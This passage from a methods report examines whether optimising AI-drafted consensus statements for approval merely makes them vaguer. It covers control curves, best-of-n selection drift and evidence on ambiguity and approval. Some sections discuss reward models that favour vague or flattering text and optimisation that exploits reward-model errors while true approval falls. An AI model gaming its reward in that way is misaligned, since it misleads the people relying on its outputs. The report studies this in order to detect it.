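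Simulation extrapolation is another way to check for shrinkage. The analyst adds extra noise to the scores, tracks how the estimates change, and projects the trend back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview answers that relied partly on scores from language models, used this method. Its main results held up, though some of the smaller effects were no longer statistically significant. If human readers have scored a subset of the statements, software can use that subset to correct the slope for the rest. Because commitment is the predictor in this regression, the software has to correct errors in predictors, and several packages correct only errors in the outcome. The methodological guide lists two, dsl and pspa, that handle both.

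All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to approval. If they are related, the bias can go in either direction, and high accuracy does little to prevent it. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), an annotator with random errors reduced a true effect of 1.0 to about 0.62. Two annotators with higher overall accuracy but systematic errors produced larger biases in the opposite direction.

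Predicted approval carries this risk too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the bias for a model's predictions that stand in for people's answers. In the terms used here, it is

bias in the slope = Cov(commitment, prediction error) / Var(commitment)

If a reward model rates the vaguer half of a pool of statements two points too high and the more specific half two points too low, its average error is zero, but the gap between the halves grows by four points. A true gap of four points would then appear as eight, making the trade-off look twice as large as it is.

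### Changing one clause

An experiment avoids many of these problems because it keeps the topic the same and assigns versions to raters at random. Each rater sees one of two versions of a statement that differ by one clause. The slope for that edit is the difference in endorsement (the share of raters who agree) divided by the difference in commitment. For D and E, which differ by the clause on the lower rate for small firms, the slope is −0.08/0.15 = −0.53.

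The number of raters needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected agreement rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 78% and 70%, n is about 470, or 940 people in all. With 240 per version, which makes the gap two standard errors wide, the study would miss it about half the time. Detecting a four-point drop, from 78% to 74%, takes about 1,800 per version. Each person can rate one version of a statement on each of ten topics, so 940 people are enough to test ten clauses with gaps of eight points.

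One experiment can also test several clauses. If a computer includes or omits each of five clauses at random, there are 32 possible versions, and every rater contributes to the estimate for every clause. Each estimate is the effect of one clause averaged over the presence or absence of the others, which *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) calls the average marginal component effect. Detecting whether one clause's effect depends on another clause takes about four times as many raters as detecting a single clause's effect of the same size.

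Randomising the text doesn't isolate the effect of commitment, because the added clause also makes the statement longer and may change its tone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from substance by padding some answers with filler and cutting content from others. A third version of D could do the same here by including a clause that is as long as the small-firm clause but adds no commitment, such as "after listening carefully to everyone's concerns". Comparing E with the padded D removes most of the effect of length.

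When a language model makes the edits, it introduces further differences. Feldman and colleagues say such interventions are rarely "surgical". In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy on film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, so a reward model appeared to score reviews lower for opening with a vowel. Having GPT-4o rewrite each review to change the opening didn't remove this false effect, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each rewrite to change the opening back. When they compared the two rewrites, both free of typos, the estimated effect was close to zero.

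For consensus statements, this method would mean making a specific statement vague, making the vague version specific again, and comparing the two rewrites. It assumes that both rewrites introduce the same unwanted changes. That is doubtful for specificity, since a model will tend to remove words when it makes a statement vague and add them when it makes one specific. With only a few dozen clauses to test, writing the edits by hand is better.

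Ambiguous clauses make the slope harder to estimate. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assumes that all readers find the same value of the feature in the same text. That assumption fails for a clause like "at a fair level", because some raters will see a strong commitment and others almost none. The experiment still measures how the words affect approval, but it can't give a change in approval per unit of commitment that applies to every reader.

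An experiment on randomly chosen clauses estimates a slope closer to that of the cloud than to that of the frontier, because many of the clauses will be bad. To estimate the frontier's slope, a study has to test the best clauses found so far at each level of commitment.

### Clauses that multiply and clauses that compensate

In a simple model, endorsement falls quickly as statements become more specific. Suppose a statement has five clauses, 90% of people accept each one, and a person endorses the whole only if she accepts every clause. If acceptance of each clause is independent of the others, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of people endorse the statement. In a group of five, the chance that everyone endorses it is 0.9²⁵, about 7%.

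The product rule also predicts that the first clause lowers endorsement by 10 points and the fifth by only 6.6, so if each clause adds one bit of specificity, the curve flattens as it falls. Because the curve is convex, maximizing a weighted sum of endorsement and specificity would select either no clauses or all five, switching at a weight of about 0.08 per bit.

Both assumptions can fail. Endorsement stays at 90% if the same 10% of people object to every clause, and falls to 50% if no two clauses share an objector. Assuming independence gives a result near the bottom of that range.

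The more important failure is that people don't have to accept every clause. Häusermann et al. observe that citizens may support a reform package while opposing parts of it, depending on how much importance they attach to each part. In an invented group of ten, each person adds up the value of the clauses and endorses the statement if the total is positive:

| Members | $15 floor | Lower rate for small firms | Both |
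|---|---|---|---|
| 5 workers | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 café owners | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 opponents | −3 | +1 | −2 |

The floor alone gets 50% support, and the floor combined with the small-firm clause gets 80%. If people endorsed a statement only when they accepted every clause, nobody would endorse the combination, because nobody likes both clauses. The workers dislike the small-firm clause, but it hurts them less than it helps the café owners.

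The wording of the second clause determines whether it also makes the statement more specific. "Small firms must have a lower rate" does, because it rules out proposals without one. "Small firms may pay less" allows cases that the floor alone would rule out, so any approval it adds comes at least partly from making the statement less specific.

Evidence from climate policy suggests that compensation sometimes increases support for costly policies. *The impact of compensatory measures on public support for carbon taxation* (2020) describes a survey experiment with 5,000 people in Sweden that varied the size of a carbon tax rise and whether an income tax cut came with it. Larger rises had less support. The tax cut could make the policy seem fairer, but its effect on support differed between people. *How Policy Packaging can increase public support for costly policies* argues that additions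 such as information campaigns, or setting revenue aside for research, can make a package more popular than the costly measure alone. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020) bases the claim in its title on a US survey experiment that randomly varied policy descriptions.

But adding something for the other side can backfire. Anthropocene's *When it comes to climate action, beware the policy bundle* (2024) reports on a study that combined climate policies with others popular among conservatives, and the combination only lost support. A drafter therefore can't assume that a concession will compensate anyone, but could test the small-firm rate by showing a random half of the raters the floor alone and the other half the floor with that rate.

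## Testing whether optimisation moves along the curve or beyond it

The slope shows roughly how much endorsement a group can gain by agreeing to a less specific statement. An evaluator has to subtract that gain before judging whether an optimised system has done more than make statements less specific.

Researchers in text summarisation had a similar problem. A summary is faithful if the article supports everything in it, and the easiest way to write a faithful summary is to copy the article's words. A method may therefore raise faithfulness simply by copying more, just as a method may raise endorsement simply by making consensus statements less specific.

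Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the article. They divided 3.8 million news sentences and their headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a separate copy of the language model BART on each group. These four control models copied to different degrees, but none was trained specifically to be faithful. Annotators then judged each model's headlines for 200 articles, with three judgments per headline. The last two columns below come from drawing straight lines between the control models' scores.

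| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.3 | 71.8 | | |
| Control 2 | 60.6 | 79.5 | | |
| Control 3 | 73.6 | 86.7 | | |
| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.9 | 89.2 | | |
| Ordinary model, trained on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
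| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE were recent methods for improving faithfulness. The first drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, and the second trains only on words that a fact-checking model accepts. Both beat the ordinary model by three or four points, but neither beat a control that copied as much. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE beat the control but loss truncation again did not.

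Ladhak and colleagues' headline data don't quite support their conclusion that most of the improvement came from extra copying. Loss truncation gained 3.8 points of faithfulness, but raising coverage from 76.1 to 79.6 adds only 0.6 points on the control curve. The other 3.2 points came from closing most of the ordinary model's gap with the control. The remaining gaps of about a point are too small to interpret, since each faithfulness score has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 points.

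The ordinary model may fall below the control curve partly because of averaging. The curve flattens as coverage rises, so a model that copies a lot in some headlines and little in others has an average below the curve, even if every headline is on it. For consensus statements, it is safer to compare each statement's endorsement with the control's at the same specificity, and then average the differences.

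Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) later compared percentage changes instead, in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. Their method checks how faithful the finished summary would be before choosing each word. On 200 news articles, it raised the share of fully factual summaries from 43.5% to 56.5%, a relative gain of 29.89%, while a score for original wording fell by 7.27%. They observe that the gain is about four times the loss.

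That ratio depends on how the scores are expressed. If the originality score had fallen from 80 to 74.2 out of 100, the same change would be a 29% rise in copying, from 20 to 25.8. The percentages also don't show how much the extra copying alone would have raised faithfulness. The method may well be a real improvement, as annotators also found its summaries the most informative of the five they compared, but a control curve is needed to show how much of the gain is due to copying.

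### Splitting a gain

For consensus statements, the control curve f(c) is the endorsement reached at commitment c without the optimisation under test. If the old statement is on this curve, the gain from an old statement to a new one is

e_new − e_old = [f(c_new) − f(c_old)] + [e_new − f(c_new)]

The first bracket is the part from moving along the curve, and the second is the part beyond it.

Suppose the old system's statement has a commitment of 0.50 and an endorsement of 0.60, and the new system's statement has a commitment of 0.35 and an endorsement of 0.74. At a commitment of 0.35, the control has an endorsement of 0.69. Of the 14-point gain in endorsement, 9 points (0.60 to 0.69) come from moving along the curve and 5 (0.69 to 0.74) come from going beyond it.

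Endorsement of the new statement is five points higher than that of the control at the same commitment, although commitment fell by 30% and endorsement rose by 23%.

If the old statement is below the curve, as the ordinary summarisation model's was, the gain has a third part, the old statement's shortfall, f(c_old) − e_old. If the control at the old commitment scored 0.63 instead of 0.60, the same 14-point gain would consist of 6 points from moving along the curve, 3 from making up the shortfall, and 5 from going beyond the curve.

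The control curve is also an estimate. If f(0.35) and the new statement's endorsement each have a standard error of 3 points, the 5-point difference from the curve has a standard error of 4.2 points. The true difference could easily be zero, so testing one pair of statements is rarely enough.

### Equal search effort

A control with only one draft at each level of commitment is too easy to beat. Suppose drafts with a commitment of 0.35 have an average endorsement of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a selector's scores correlate 0.5 with real endorsement. The draft it scores highest out of 16 will then have an average endorsement of 0.69. This appears to be 0.09 beyond the curve because the selector chose from 16 drafts while the control had one, and any selector with some information about endorsement would do better than the average draft.

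The same objection applies to the selector in the summarisation study. It took the four control models' summaries of an article and picked the least copied one that a fact-checking model accepted. Each control produced only one summary per article, so some of the selector's 2.5-point advantage may come from having four to choose from.

A fair control uses the same drafting model and number of drafts, includes a selection step, and differs only in the component under test. When the test is of a new reward model, the old one should choose the control statements. When the test is of optimisation for approval in general, a model that scores the quality of the writing without seeing anyone's opinions could choose them. In either case, the control runs at several levels of commitment, with a full batch of drafts at each level.

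### Catching up and shifting the frontier

Economists split productivity growth in much the same way, using the Malmquist index. They score a firm's efficiency by comparing its output with the frontier, which is the most that any firm could produce from the same inputs. Førsund (2015), in *Productivity Interpretations of the Farrell Efficiency Measures and the Malmquist Index*, explains that the index is the product of two terms. Catching up is the change in the firm's distance from the frontier of its own period, and frontier shift is the change in the frontier itself.

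In *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries*, Fare, Grosskopf and colleagues (1994) applied the Malmquist productivity index to 17 countries from 1979 to 1988. Productivity growth in the United States was slightly above average and came entirely from the shifting frontier. Japan's growth was the highest, and almost half of it came from catching up to the frontier.

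Kumar and Russell (2002), in *Technological Change, Technological Catch-up, and Capital Deepening*, add a third term for movement along the frontier, which in their case is growth from having more capital per worker. This three-way split is the closest match for consensus statements. Suppose a system used to return C from the invented minimum-wage pool, with a commitment of 0.35 and an endorsement of 62%. It now returns the newly drafted statement N, with 0.55 and 86%. The frontier's height at each commitment, before and after N, gives the three parts:

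| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up: C was below the old frontier | 0.78 − 0.62 | +16 |
| Moving along the old frontier, from 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.70 − 0.78 | −8 |
| Frontier shift at 0.55 | 0.86 − 0.70 | +16 |
| Total | 0.86 − 0.62 | +24 |

Here the movement along the frontier is towards more commitment, which lowers endorsement, but the other two parts together raise it by more.

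A system can shift the frontier of a fixed pool of statements by writing new ones, for example after a round of critiques, but not by only selecting from the pool. The experiments by Chooi and colleagues include both tasks. In one, a GPT model selects the best bridging position from 100 participants' statements. In the other, it writes a new statement after reading existing ones. Only the second task could produce something like N.

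Førsund warns against treating the parts as causes. The split assumes that a firm gets the full benefit of the frontier shift and counts everything else as catching up. If the frontier for consensus statements shifts after someone adds a critique round, the critiques may not have caused it, because the second batch of drafts alone might have produced N. Frontiers can also cross, with a new system doing better on vague statements and worse on specific ones, so the shift needs to be reported at several levels of commitment.

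### How far best-of-n selection drifts

Best-of-n selection changes commitment whenever the selector's scores are correlated with it. The size of the change has a simple formula if scores and commitment are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the relation between them. A draft's commitment is then

c = μ + ρσz + ε

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of commitment among the drafts, z is the draft's score in standard deviations from the average score, and ρ is the correlation between score and commitment. The remainder ε has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the highest z therefore leaves ε at zero on average, and the expected change in commitment is

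drift = ρ · σ · m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives the general version, for a draft of any rank, and credits it to David and Galambos.

With ρ = −0.3, σ = 0.2 and n = 16, the drift is −0.3 × 0.2 × 1.77, or about −0.11. The formula works for endorsement too. If scores correlate 0.6 with real endorsement, which has a standard deviation of 0.15, selection has these effects:

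| Drafts (n) | m_n | Change in commitment | Change in endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.11 | +0.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.15 | +0.23 |

Both changes are proportional to m_n, so the average winner moves in a straight line across the plot as n grows. Here it gains 1.5 points of endorsement for each 0.01 of commitment it loses, whether there are two drafts or 100. Going from 16 drafts to 100 moves the average winner less than half as far as going from one to 16.

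With 16 drafts, the winners' commitment still has a standard deviation of 0.19 around this average, so the drift can't be seen in a single result. Detecting a difference of 0.11 between single drafts and winners of 16 takes about 55 questions in each group.

Real scores are only roughly normal, and commitment can't fall below zero. In the eight-statement pool, where endorsement and commitment correlate at −0.79, the formula predicts that the more popular of two drafts will have an average commitment of 0.39, close to the actual 0.37. For the most popular of four, it predicts 0.30, but the actual figure is 0.21. With only eight statements, the pool is far from normally distributed, and four draws use up half of it.

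### When the selector favours bland text

The formula uses the correlation between commitment and the selector's score, which may differ from people's real approval. Suppose half the variance in a reward model's scores reflects real approval, which is unrelated to commitment, and the other half is error, which correlates −0.42 with commitment. The scores then correlate −0.42 × √0.5 = −0.30 with commitment. Selecting from 16 drafts would lower commitment by the same 0.11, even though people don't prefer vague statements.

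There is evidence of such a bias in general-purpose reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) produced pairs of answers in which one was vaguer, making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The questions were about language technology, where a vague answer is rarely useful. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the 100 pairs. Five features, including vagueness, length and flattery, had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

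These models rated chatbot answers, and an answer with many broad claims is different from a policy that permits almost everything. A reward model trained to predict agreement with consensus statements may have a weaker bias, or the opposite one. Correlating its scores with the measured commitment of a random sample of drafts is an easy way to check. Repeating the calculation with human ratings shows how much of the correlation comes from people rather than the reward model.

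Repairing a biased selector can cause new problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the biased answer as worse. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% across the five features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. It describes earlier work in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A reward for including figures and dates could similarly favour long statements. After any repair, the selector's correlations with length, tone and commitment all need checking.

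The normal model also rules out the possibility that optimising the score lowers real endorsement. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that if true values and errors are jointly normal, and the true values vary more than the errors, optimising the score also improves the true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) similarly argues that independent noise makes the real gain smaller than the predicted one but can't reverse it. In its experiments, however, the true reward eventually fell as the predicted reward kept rising. Real endorsement could also fall at high n, and only human ratings would reveal it.

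### A test protocol

The following design tests whether optimising for approval moves statements along the control curve or beyond it.

1. **Fix the measures first.** Choose the endorsement measure, the list of cases, a word limit and the smallest gain that would matter, before anyone generates a draft. To check that the list of cases is long enough, Dong and colleagues recomputed their ambiguity scores from random subsets of cases and raters. The ranking of statements settled well before they reached the full 60 cases and 30 simulated raters, although this can't reveal kinds of case that the list leaves out.
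2. **Collect opinions on about 60 questions.** Each question needs a group whose members disagree.
3. **Increase n.** Generate 64 drafts per question from the members' opinions. Have the reward model choose from the first draft alone, then from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64.
4. **Build the controls.** For each n, generate the same number of drafts at each of three levels of commitment, and let a selector that hasn't seen the opinions choose one per level. If a winner is vaguer than the vaguest control, add a control at its level instead of extending the curve.
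5. **Add a baseline written without seeing the opinions.** Chooi and colleagues include a prompt of this kind, which asks for a bridging statement on the topic and provides no participants' statements. If its output does as well as the system's at the same commitment, the system may only be writing what almost anybody would sign.
6. **Collect fresh human ratings.** After selection, members of the population the statements are for rate them in random order without labels.
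7. **Score commitment separately.** Use different readers, and don't replace commitment with an overall quality score. One scoring prompt from Ravi and colleagues combines specificity with clarity, coherence, use of evidence and balance, so a vague but balanced statement could still score well.
8. **Split the gain.** For each winner, subtract the endorsement of the control at the same commitment and the same n. Average the differences over questions, and resample whole questions to get the margin of error.

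This produces 17 statements per question, made up of four winners, 12 controls and the baseline. With 60 questions and 30 raters per statement, the study needs 30,600 ratings, or about 2,000 people giving 15 each. Sixty questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of six points if the difference between a winner and its control has a standard deviation of 16 points across questions, including rating error. A smaller version could drop n = 4 and n = 64 and keep everything else.

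| Commitment as n rises | Endorsement against the control at the same commitment and n | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Same | The system moves along the curve. Asking for vaguer statements would have worked as well. |
| Falls | Higher | The gain is partly along the curve and partly beyond it, and the split gives the proportions. |
| Steady | Higher | The system finds better statements without making them vaguer. |
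| Rises | Higher | The system finds statements that are more specific and also more popular than the control. |
| Rises | Same | The system moves along the curve towards specificity. |
| Steady | Same | Optimising for approval adds nothing to an equally thorough search for good writing. |
| Falls | Lower | The selector favours vagueness more than people do, or chooses poor vague statements. |
| Rises | Lower | The selector favours specific statements that people don't like. |

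Two other results would change how to interpret any row. If predicted endorsement keeps rising with n while human ratings level off or fall, the system is exploiting errors in its reward model, and n should be lower. If the baseline matches the winners, the members' opinions aren't contributing, even when the winners beat the controls.

"Same" in the table means the margin of error excludes any gain or loss large enough to matter. An estimate of three points, plus or minus five, fits several rows, and the only way to tell which one applies is to test more questions.

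## Do vaguer statements win more approval?

The worry about bland statements depends on the assumption that people approve of vague statements more readily than specific ones. If they don't, a selector that accurately maximises approval wouldn't favour vagueness. In theory, vagueness can raise or lower approval, depending on how people judge a statement that leaves several options open.

### Three kinds of reader

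Suppose a statement permits a range of wages, and each reader finds only some wages acceptable. A hopeful reader approves of the statement if at least one permitted wage is acceptable. A cautious reader approves only if every permitted wage is acceptable, and an averaging reader approves if at least half are.

In this example, the possible wages are the eleven whole-dollar amounts from $10 to $20. A café owner accepts $12 to $16 and a union organiser accepts $16 to $20. The table shows who approves of four possible statements if both people follow the same rule.

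| Statement | Commitment (bits) | Hopeful | Cautious | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$10–20" | 0 | both | neither | neither |
| "$14–18" | 1.14 | both | neither | both |
| "$14–15" | 2.46 | owner | owner | owner |
| "$16" | 3.46 | both | both | both |

Replacing "$14–15" with "$10–20" wins the approval of a hopeful organiser, because the wage might turn out to be $16 or more. Among cautious readers, it wins no new approval and loses the owner's, because the owner would accept $14 or $15 but not $10 or $20. It also loses the approval of an averaging owner, who accepts only five of the eleven wages. But both averaging readers approve of "$14–18", so their approval can rise at first as a statement gets vaguer and then fall.

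Widening a range keeps every hopeful reader who already approved but adds no cautious ones. If all readers are cautious, a drafter can therefore narrow any statement without losing support, so there is no trade-off between endorsement and specificity. The trade-off exists when enough readers are hopeful. Suppose half the group shares the owner's views and half the organiser's, and the proportion of hopeful to cautious readers is the same in both halves. "$14–15" gets 50% approval, while "$10–20" gets approval from all the hopeful readers and none of the cautious ones, so the vaguer statement gets more approval if hopeful readers are a majority.

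"$16" beats both, whatever the mix, because it is the only wage that everybody accepts. If the organiser wanted at least $17, no wage would be acceptable to everybody. Two cautious readers then could not agree on anything, although two averaging readers could still agree on "$15–18".

These rules apply to weak statements, where readers know which wages are permitted and only have to weigh them. With an ambiguous statement such as "pay a fair wage", readers first have to decide what it permits. If the owner takes it to mean $12 to $16 and the organiser $16 to $20, both will approve, even if they are cautious. If each suspects that the wording favours the other side, cautious readers will both reject it. The effect of ambiguity therefore depends on whose interpretation readers expect to prevail.

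### The least willing member

Some groups adopt a proposal unless a member blocks it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model this rule with a quantity they call bite, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a proposal demands of the members it affects. A member who dislikes a proposal will still let it pass if its bite is no higher than

x̄_i = (b_i + c_i + βL_i) / g_i

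Here b_i is the member's benefit from the group reaching a decision, c_i is the cost of using a veto, and βL_i is the future cooperation that a veto would put at risk, discounted because it comes later. The member's loss for each unit of bite is g_i. The most demanding proposal that can pass is

x* = min { 1, x̄_1, …, x̄_n }

Suppose three members each have b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and βL = 0.1, and their values of g are 0.5, 0.8 and 2. Their limits are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so no statement with a bite above 0.2 can pass. Turning the first two members into enthusiasts would not raise this cap. If the third member had more to lose from a veto, with βL at 0.5, the cap would rise to 0.4.

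Under this rule, a proposer can get a text passed by asking for less. The proposer can do this while making the text more specific, because how much a text demands (its bite) differs from how much it rules out (its commitment). For example, "Keep the minimum wage exactly where it is" rules out every other wage but requires nothing new from employers.

The Antarctic Treaty meetings, where any state with voting rights can block a measure, provide an example. In 2022 China and Russia objected to a plan that would have expanded two protected marine areas. The United States then revised the plan to keep the areas at their original size and set their upper boundary 20 metres below the sea surface. The commission that manages the region's fisheries approved this version in 2023, and the treaty meeting adopted it in 2024. The revised plan asked for less than the original, but its new boundary was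 precise. China has also opposed special protection for emperor penguins as a species, yet in 2025 it co-proposed a revised management plan for a single colony.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also compared 366 working papers submitted to these meetings since 1991. The meetings immediately adopted 80% of the proposals to revise an existing arrangement but only 38% of the proposals for new ones. Adjusting for agenda, period and type of site reduces the difference from 42 percentage points to 28. This fits the model, since a revision is usually a smaller request than a new arrangement, but many of the revisions were scheduled reviews that would probably have passed anyway. Delay also explains part of the gap, since among proposals with enough follow-up, 97% of revisions and 83% of new arrangements had led to an adopted text within two meetings.

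A lack of objections is a poor measure of endorsement, so a vague text that nobody blocks may have few real supporters. In the model, members may stand aside because they mildly favour a proposal but don't want to say so, because blocking isn't worth the trouble, or because they fear losing future cooperation. Suppose the minutes of 100 passed decisions show that somebody stood aside in 10 and that every member actively supported 30. The other 60 are unclear, so the share that passed with somebody standing aside could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

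### Bridging on Pol.is

Dong and colleagues used their DELTA score to test whether more ambiguous texts have broader support in real data. They expected this because an ambiguous text can postpone disagreement until somebody has to apply it.

The first test used four Pol.is consultations, one from 2015 about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three that were part of Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate policy. Pol.is had sorted the participants in each consultation into two camps, and a statement's bridging score was the lower of the two camps' agreement rates. The test included only statements that at least 20% of each camp had responded to.

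| Consultation | Statements scored | Statements in the test | Size of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 72 | 63 | 410 and 398 |
| Production and consumption | 275 | 126 | 540 and 134 |
| Housing | 314 | 91 | 335 and 705 |
| Energy | 515 | 133 | 206 and 984 |

None of the four had a statistically significant linear correlation between ambiguity and bridging. Because the 20% cut-off was a judgment call, Dong and colleagues also calculated rank correlations at every cut-off from 0 to 90%, stopping when fewer than 20 statements remained. For Uber and for production and consumption, the correlation stayed between −0.30 and +0.16, and its error interval always included zero. For housing, it was about −0.15 with no cut-off, which they attribute to statements with few votes. One high cut-off gave a significant positive correlation for housing, but with about 120 intervals on the plot, a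 result like that is to be expected by chance.

The energy dataset was the exception, because more ambiguous statements had less support across the divide at every cut-off. The correlation was significant for cut-offs from 10% to 40%, where it ranged from −0.14 to −0.30. Dong and colleagues call this result suggestive because it appeared in only one dataset and the linear correlation was weaker.

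The results are good evidence against a strong benefit from ambiguity, but they don't rule out a weak one. The margin of error on the correlation is between about ±0.17 and ±0.25 for a single consultation, and pooling all four would reduce it to about ±0.10. Noise in the simulated ambiguity scores could also halve any real correlation, so that +0.20 would appear as about +0.10.

DELTA gives high scores to statements that are irrelevant to the test cases, which may also push these correlations down. The test cases for each consultation came from only 30 of its statements, and the energy consultation had 515 statements to score. A comment on an unusual subject might score as ambiguous because few cases touched on it, and might also be unpopular. This could explain why energy had the most negative result, although nobody has checked.

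Weak statements cause another problem because DELTA scores them as unambiguous. If they are popular, they raise average support at the unambiguous end of the scale and make ambiguous statements look less popular by comparison. The Pol.is results therefore don't show whether people like statements that are clear but settle very little.

Finally, if ambiguous statements lead more people to pass, the test misses part of their cost, because the agreement rates leave out passes.

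### Strong agreement in the Habermas Machine data

The second test used ratings from a UK study of the Habermas Machine, covering eight questions such as whether to raise the retirement age. (A ninth, on whether the internet has been good for humanity, didn't ask for a policy.) Dong and colleagues scored 612 winning statements, between 72 and 82 per question. A winning statement was the draft with the best average ranking among those its group saw. They kept only the 203 rounds in which at least one member started out in favour of the proposal and at least one against, which left 1,706 ratings on the seven-point agreement scale.

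As statements became more ambiguous, the share of people who strongly agreed fell significantly, and the combined share who chose the mildest form of agreement or the neutral answer rose by about the same amount. The share who disagreed changed only modestly. Ambiguity therefore did little to win over opponents, while supporters seem to have become less enthusiastic.

A change like this affects each measure of endorsement differently. Suppose that out of every hundred people, ten move from "strongly agree", five to the mildest level of agreement and five to neutral. The share who strongly agree falls by ten points, the share who at least somewhat agree falls by five, and the mean rating falls by 0.25. The number of people who disagree doesn't change.

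Most of the group were probably not hopeful readers, because an ambiguous statement would then have won over some opponents. Dong and colleagues suggest that ambiguous statements fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice, and that bridging may depend more on finding concrete solutions both sides can endorse.

That is plausible, but these data can't establish it. Nobody assigned ambiguity at random, and Dong and colleagues didn't adjust for length in either test. Participants in the original study tended to prefer longer statements, so if the ambiguous winners were also shorter, length could explain some of the fall in strong agreement. Dong and colleagues also list extreme rhetoric as a possible confounder and, for Pol.is, machine translation, since GPT-5 translated every comment from Chinese or German. The ambiguity scores also came from simulated readers rather than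 people.

Using only winning statements may also hide part of the relationship between ambiguity and approval, because vague drafts that people disliked are missing from the data. Ambiguity may therefore reduce approval more among ordinary drafts than among winners.

### Principles and their applications

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) found a large difference in the other direction. They interviewed a random 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Voters first responded to five abstract statements, such as "the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each one.

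The interviewers then asked voters about ten applications of these principles, such as whether an admitted Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city favouring Communism, and whether only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects. None of the ten got the same answer from 90% of voters, in either city or in both combined. On six of them, the split in both cities was closer to 50–50 than to unanimity. A majority contradicted the principles on four of the ten in Ann Arbor and on six in Tallahassee. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor.

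The principles were popular even though, read literally, they commit people to more than any one of their applications does. Prothro and Grigg give the reasoning for one principle. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, then people who pay no tax should have a vote on tax-funded projects. The principle also implies many other applications, and anyone who read it literally and answered consistently would have to accept them all. If everyone did so, the principle could be no more popular than its least popular application.

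Yet 81.5% of the highly educated voters in Tallahassee, and 75.8% in Ann Arbor, wanted to restrict this vote to taxpayers. Even if only 94.7% of the Tallahassee group endorsed the principle, the lowest rate found for any principle, at least 76% of the group endorsed both the principle and a rule that contradicts it. They must have read unstated exceptions into the principle or not thought about such cases. Either way, people who approved of the same wording didn't all accept the same consequences, so the high approval came from ambiguity rather than weakness.

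Prothro and Grigg accept that people interpreted the statements differently. They infer that voters who would not let a Communist speak were responding to Communism rather than to free speech, since the same voters supported free speech in general.

The size of the drop is a poor guide to how much approval a statement would lose if an average clause were added. The applications included the election of Communists and speeches against religion, which were bound to divide American voters in the 1950s. More voters gave the democratic answer when the application was less provocative. In Ann Arbor, for instance, more than 90% of highly educated voters gave it about a speech in favour of nationalising the railways and big industries.

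The wording may also have widened the gap. Agreeing with any of the five principles counted as supporting democracy, but six of the ten applications proposed a restriction, so agreeing with those counted as opposing it. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would have looked inconsistent. This can't fully explain the gap, because the four positively worded applications also failed to reach 90%.

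### Candidates who leave the amount open

Survey experiments on election candidates come closer to isolating the effect of vagueness. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) asked 1,001 American adults about public services on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. Each person then chose between candidates. A precise candidate took one position on the scale, while a vague one covered three neighbouring positions, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much.

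Tomz and Van Houweling call the second candidate ambiguous, but in this report's terms the candidate's position is weak, because a diagram showed voters exactly which three positions it covered and they had no reason to disagree about what it allowed. Its commitment is log₂(7/3), or 1.22 bits, compared with 2.81 bits for the precise position.

The usual theory of such choices is a smoother version of the three reader rules. Suppose a voter wants services to stay as they are. The precise candidate would make a medium cut, two steps from what the voter wants. The vague candidate might make a small, medium or large cut, one, two or three steps away. If the voter's loss is proportional to the distance, the voter likes both candidates equally. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the vague candidate's average loss is 4.67 against 4 for the precise one, so the voter prefers the precise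 one. If it grows with the square root, the average is 1.38 against 1.41, so the voter prefers the vague one.

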